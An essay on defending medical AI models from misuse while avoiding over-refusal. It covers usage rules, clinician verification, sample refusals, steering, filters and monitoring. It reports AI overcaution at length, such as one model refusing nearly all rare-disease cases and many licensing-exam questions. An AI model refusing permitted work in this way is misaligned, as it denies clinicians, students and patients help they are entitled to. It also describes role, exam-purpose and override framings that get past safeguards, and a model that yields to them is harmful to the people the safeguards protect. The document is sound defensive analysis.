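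## Defending a medical model without blocking legitimate users

A model cannot check what users say about themselves or their reasons, so a deployer must decide in advance how much such statements should count. Written rules and identity checks come first because they determine what the later defences must enforce. Nearly every defence also blocks some people with a good reason to ask.

### Defining the permitted use

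A rule should specify what content a group of users may receive, rather than which reasons for requesting it are acceptable. Anyone can satisfy a rule that allows doses for educational purposes by mentioning an exam. A rule against giving individual doses to members of the public applies whatever purpose the user states, and a tester can check any answer against it.

Corbeil and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for patients. Their five policies prohibit dangerous advice, overconfident diagnoses, unlicensed practice, health misinformation, and bias or stigma. None requires a strict refusal, so a limited answer with warnings counts as safe, scoring 2 on their five-point harm scale. Their separate test for clinicians' requests follows the American Medical Association's code of ethics.

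Written rules don't enforce themselves, and they can be too broad. For example, the policy on unlicensed practice prohibits recommending specific dosages, so a model that followed it literally could not tell a parent the dose printed on a packet of children's painkillers.

### Verifying professionals outside the chat

Role framing works when a model treats a claimed profession as real. A deployer can instead check each user's profession once, at sign-up, and let the account determine what that user may see. HLTH's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Clinicians to Expand AI Support* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched such a service in April 2026. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, applicants need a US provider number and a licence that an outside company can verify.

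The service accepts physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. It excludes medical students, most nurses, radiographers and all clinicians abroad, although OpenAI plans to add countries. The help page lists evidence review and documentation among the uses but not reading scans, so verification may not unlock image readings for radiologists.

The page has no rule for someone who merely claims to be a doctor in an ordinary chat. OpenAI's Model Spec implies one because it lets operators, but not users, lift the caution about medical advice. Under that rule, a model can take an unverified claim into account when it answers, but must keep the caution.

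Verifying a user's profession fails when colleagues or relatives share an account. It also doesn't show what the user intends, so a licensed doctor could still use the model to commit insurance fraud. It does nothing to stop users who claim no profession and instead state a purpose for the request or tell the model to disregard ethical considerations.

### Instructions and example refusals

In theory, an operator's standing instructions can address every kind of framing. They can set the model's scope, state that a user's purpose doesn't change it, and tell the model to judge a medical claim on its content even if a doctor supposedly approved it.

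A model may not obey a written rule about what it can answer. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four open VLMs written rules about which school and college subjects they could discuss. The models refused only 0 to 28.5% of the questions outside the permitted subjects. LLaVA-1.5-7B, given a rule that permitted mathematics, refused 18% of the prohibited questions and 35% of the permitted ones. These are older models with weak safety training. Current commercial models probably follow such rules better, but an operator should test this before relying on it.

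Showing a model examples can work better than giving it rules. Xue and colleagues designed a defence for medical VLMs that puts sample questions and answers before the user's request. It needs no further training, and clinicians don't have to write the samples because language models do. WizardLM-13B, which has no safety training, wrote harmful questions about medical images, and the researchers paired them with refusals. GPT-4o wrote harmless clinical questions with helpful answers. For each request, the software draws samples at random from this pool, so the model's answer becomes $y = f(x, c; \theta)$, where $c$ is the set of samples.

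The table shows what happened when every sample was a refusal.

| Sample refusals | LLaVA-Med v1: harmful requests answered | LLaVA-Med v1: benign requests refused | LLaVA-Med v1.5: harmful requests answered | LLaVA-Med v1.5: benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 2.1% | 61.5% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% | 42.6% | 4.6% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 4.7% |
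| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% | 47.3% | 4.7% |

Four samples cut the older model's attack success rate by 59 percentage points, to 13.4%, but the model then refused more than a fifth of the benign questions. That is still far better than random refusal, which would have had to reject about 82% of the benign questions to reach the same attack success rate.

Xue and colleagues conclude that using more samples reduces over-refusal. For the older model, however, going from four samples to 16 also more than doubled the share of harmful requests it answered, so part of the improvement came from a weaker defence. The newer model lost little on benign questions at any setting, but it still answered more than 40% of the harmful ones.

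To soften the trade-off, the researchers mixed refusals with helpful answers. If $n^h$ is the number of refusals and $n^b$ the number of helpful answers, the mixing ratio is

$$\alpha = \frac{n^h}{n^h + n^b}.$$

A higher $\alpha$ makes the model stricter. The model refused the most requests, both harmful and legitimate, when the refusal samples came last. When the helpful answers came last, it complied with harmful requests about as often as it did without any defence. The samples nearest the question apparently have the most influence. Random order gave results in between, and the researchers chose it as their default.

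The defence also reduced the success of attacks that add invisible noise to the image or a computed suffix to the text, and of two published jailbreak templates, one of which relies on role-play. None of these tests measures the effect of a purpose framing or an override instruction on its own. The harmful questions were also all short and clear, so the results don't show how the defence handles a fraudulent request that looks like coursework.

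Keyword scoring is another weakness, because the sample refusals contain the same apologies used to detect refusals. A model that copied the apology and then answered anyway would have counted as safe.

### Steering a model to refuse by subject

Yang and colleagues also built an alternative to written rules, which they call CR-VLM. It changes the model's internal state rather than its instructions. They ran each prohibited question through the model twice, once alone and once with a stock refusal attached, and averaged the difference:

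$$s = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h(x, r) - h(x)\right], \qquad h_{\text{target}}(x) = h(x) + \lambda s.$$

Here $D$ is the set of prohibited training questions, $r$ is the refusal, $h$ is the internal state at a chosen layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. They then trained a small add-on network to move prohibited questions towards the target and leave permitted ones where they were. Another part of the training made the network use the image as well as the text to decide whether to refuse.

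With 200 permitted and 200 prohibited training questions per subject, the four models refused 79.5 to 99.5% of the prohibited questions and 0 to 10.5% of the permitted ones, by human count. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data, refusals of prohibited questions ranged from 7.5 to 100%. When the researchers removed the term that keeps the two kinds of adjustment apart, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 80.5 to 100% of the permitted questions.

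In principle, this method suits purpose framings, because a biology question is still about biology when the user mentions an exam. But Yang and colleagues did not test framings or medical images, and medicine is harder because a patient and a radiologist can send the same X-ray with the same question, so the subject matter doesn't distinguish them. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital could try it on MedGemma but not on a model it reaches through an API.

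### Partial answers instead of refusals

*OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of over-refusal with 80,000 prompts, described refusal as a "false binary", since a model can respond without refusing or giving the harmful answer. OpenAI built this idea into the training of GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues describe three permitted responses: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

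During training, one grader scores how safe the answer is ($s_i$) and another how helpful it is ($h_i$), each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

With invented numbers, a complete but dangerous answer might score $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, a bare refusal $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and a useful general explanation $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$. The model therefore learns to help as far as the rules allow. Lying about their purpose should help users less, because the safety grader judges whether the answer itself would make harm easier. But if a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information.

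OpenAI compared two experimental models that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. But the automated graders found a small decline in safety on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. In a separate set on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for its predecessor o3.

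The evaluation covered illicit activity, sexual content, hate and private data, not ordinary medical advice. For a question about a dose, a comparable partial answer might explain what the dose depends on, list the signs of poisoning and say where to get the exact figure. This approach can still fail if a user collects the missing details over several questions, or if someone in an emergency needs the missing detail.

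### Checking requests and answers

A simple input filter searches for phrases typical of override instructions. It catches the framing that had the least effect on MedGemma but misses the exam framing, which had the most, because a request framed that way looks like an ordinary exam question. A filter that classifies requests by topic can catch the exam framing, but it will also block real students.

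An output check screens the answer before the user sees it, so it can apply the same standard whatever purpose the user claimed. It needs the user's verified status, or it will block image readings for radiologists as well as for patients. It also has to evaluate the answer's meaning, because pattern matching can miss answers that agree with a dangerous claim. Buskila's judge, which used pattern matching, may have missed such answers.

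A system can pass a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic says that when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 block a request about biology, chemistry or the life sciences, the request may fall back to Opus 5. The user then loses some capability but still gets an answer.

This doesn't always happen. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,945 refusals through Anthropic's API, at a time when the documented fallback was Opus 4.8. The API named Fable 5 as the model every time, with no sign of a fallback. On one benchmark, 266 of 305 refusals contained no text, which suggests that something stopped the request before the model answered. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so a check may have stepped in after the model had begun to write.

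### What over-refusal costs

Medical VLMs have refused too many legitimate requests before. In the 2024 CARES benchmark, Xia and colleagues found that LLaVA-Med declined up to 90% of benign requests for medical advice but only 30% of harmful requests. Xue and colleagues found far lower refusal rates for LLaVA-Med, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which benign questions a tester chooses.

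Fable 5 had a similar problem in mid-2026. Okonkwo and colleagues tested it on eight biomedical benchmarks, and it refused 8.0 to 99.4% of questions on six of them. The two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of questions on the text benchmarks. With images, Fable 5 refused 41.5% of questions about tissue slides and none of the 429 about radiology.

Medical students would have been the first to notice Fable 5's refusals. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the published shares imply that the model refused about 30% of the questions from Step 1, which covers basic science, and about 3% of the rest. The exam format did not prevent these refusals. When refusals are counted as errors, Fable 5 ranks last of four models on MedQA, with 79.7% correct, although it got 96.6% right when it answered.

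For clinicians, the worst result was on a benchmark of rare diseases, where Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The role framing in the original prompt described the model as a decision support system for a specialist. When Okonkwo and colleagues sent the refused cases again with neutral wording, the model answered 104 of them (9.3%). They did not repeat the original prompt for comparison, so some of those answers may be due to chance.

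The effect of the new wording seems to have varied by disease. The study attributes its refusal rates for the benchmark's four collections to the original prompt, but those rates imply exactly 1,011 refusals, the same total as in the rerun. If they belong to the rerun, neutral wording got answers for 42 of 82 refused cases in one collection, where the answered cases were mostly adults with autoimmune diseases. In another, where most refusals involved severe metabolic disorders of childhood, it got answers for two of 624.

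Anthropic deliberately started with a broad filter so that it could give users access while it continued to work on the safeguards, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. On 7 August 2026 it announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that the new version allows more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical tasks, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. Okonkwo and colleagues tested the model before this change, so their rates describe the old filter. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company has since set up an access programme for biology with the US government, which again bases the decision on the account rather than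 the chat.

Other recent measurements are much lower. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice, so sounding like a professional did not guarantee an answer. Fable 5 refused three, all about neurodegenerative disease.

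### How strict to make a filter

Safer models don't necessarily refuse more harmless requests. *BioTIER* (2026) notes that OR-Bench found a strong link, across 32 models, between blocking toxic prompts and rejecting harmless ones. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant link across 72 models ($\rho = -0.099$, $p = 0.408$), which refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. A better model can block more harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, but just making an existing filter stricter will usually increase both kinds of refusal.

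Suppose that a service receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests blocked | 70% | 95% |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests missed | 30 | 5 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 99 | 792 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 41% | 11% |

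The strict filter stops 25 more harmful requests and blocks 693 more legitimate ones, or about 28 for each extra harmful request it stops. It is worth using only if missing a harmful request does at least 28 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. That may well be true for requests about suicide methods, but it is much less likely for questions about chest X-rays, where the main danger is a wrong reading.

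The answer also depends on who uses the service. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the strict filter would block only 2.5 additional legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. A deployer can also reduce the harm of wrongful blocks by partially answering blocked requests or sending them to another model or a person.

### When to answer with uncertainty

The argument for answering is strongest when the user cannot get help elsewhere. *IatroBench* describes a patient on a daily sedative whose psychiatrist has retired and who will run out of tablets weeks before the next appointment. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus withheld a schedule for reducing the dose in all five answers to the patient, but gave one in all five when a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. Across 22 matched pairs of questions, all five models in the comparison left out more of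 the necessary information when answering the patient than when answering the doctor.

The doctor's version also differed in wording and clinical detail, so the claimed profession may explain only part of the gap. The size of the gap also depends on the grader. Claude Opus graded its own answers in the main evaluation. An independent judge found almost no gap for Claude Opus (0.06 on a four-point scale), though it found an average gap of 0.22.

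The same example also supports some caution. Claude still helped the patient by warning against stopping suddenly, listing the signs of an emergency and suggesting several ways to get a temporary prescription. The schedule it withheld would not have fully solved the problem, because too few tablets remained for a safe reduction, and no guideline endorses the short schedule in the benchmark's reference answer.

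A model's stated uncertainty is useful only if the answers it marks as unsure are more likely to be wrong. In CARES, Xia and colleagues asked six VLMs whether they were sure of each answer. They counted the reply as correct if the model said it was sure and was right, or said it was unsure and was wrong. The models' average scores ranged from 33 to 51%, and random replies would have scored 50%. Those models are old, but a deployer should run the same test before letting a model report its confidence in its reading of a scan.

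A reasonable policy is for the model to answer when the information is standard and delay is dangerous, and to include what remains uncertain. The model should decline to read an image if the picture is inadequate or nobody has tested the model on that kind of scan, and the refusal should include where to get a reading. These reasons for answering don't apply to requests for help with fraud or self-harm.

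### Monitoring and retesting

Filters usually judge one message at a time, so they can miss a user who asks again and then adds a purpose, as Huppertz and colleagues did with GPT-4V. A monitor that works across messages can flag when a user resubmits an image with a new purpose after a refusal. It can also detect signs of distress spread across a long conversation, but this helps only if someone can respond quickly. The monitor will also flag some persistent clinicians, so a flag should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

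Monitoring requires storing conversations, which in a hospital contain patient data. Anthropic has announced a system for business customers that keeps this data on infrastructure the customer controls, and says it will introduce it in phases.

An update can undo any of these defences or make them too strict. After Corbeil and colleagues adapted Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, to clinical tasks through further medical training, its average harm score on clinicians' requests rose from 1.46 to 1.99. A company that moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 in July 2026 would instead have found the defences too strict. Before each change, a deployer should rerun a fixed set of harmful and legitimate requests in every language the service supports, testing each request several times with and without each kind of framing. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused no open-ended medical questions in English but refused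 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu.

### What researchers should report

Along with a model's name, researchers should report its exact identifier, the platform, the dates and any settings that affect the output. For example, Anthropic updated Fable 5's filter on its own platforms on 6 August 2026, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a time, the same model could refuse a question on one platform and answer it on another.

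Okonkwo and colleagues set a good example by reporting refusals separately and giving accuracy both with and without them. They also logged the API's stated reason for ending each response. In IatroBench, GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty answers that could easily be mistaken for refusals, but 85 of them had hit the length limit. Fable 5's empty answers, by contrast, came with an explicit refusal code.

A report should state how many times the researchers sent each request, whether they changed the wording between attempts, and which answer they scored. It should include the refusal rate on the first attempt, even when later attempts succeed. Okonkwo and colleagues sent each question once under their main prompt and acknowledge that they could not measure how stable the refusals were.

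Researchers should describe every role, purpose and instruction in the prompt, including the standing instructions. If publishing the exact wording would help people obtain dangerous content, researchers can name the kind of framing and share the wording privately with the developer. A team that told the model the questions were educational should also run a sample of the questions without that statement.
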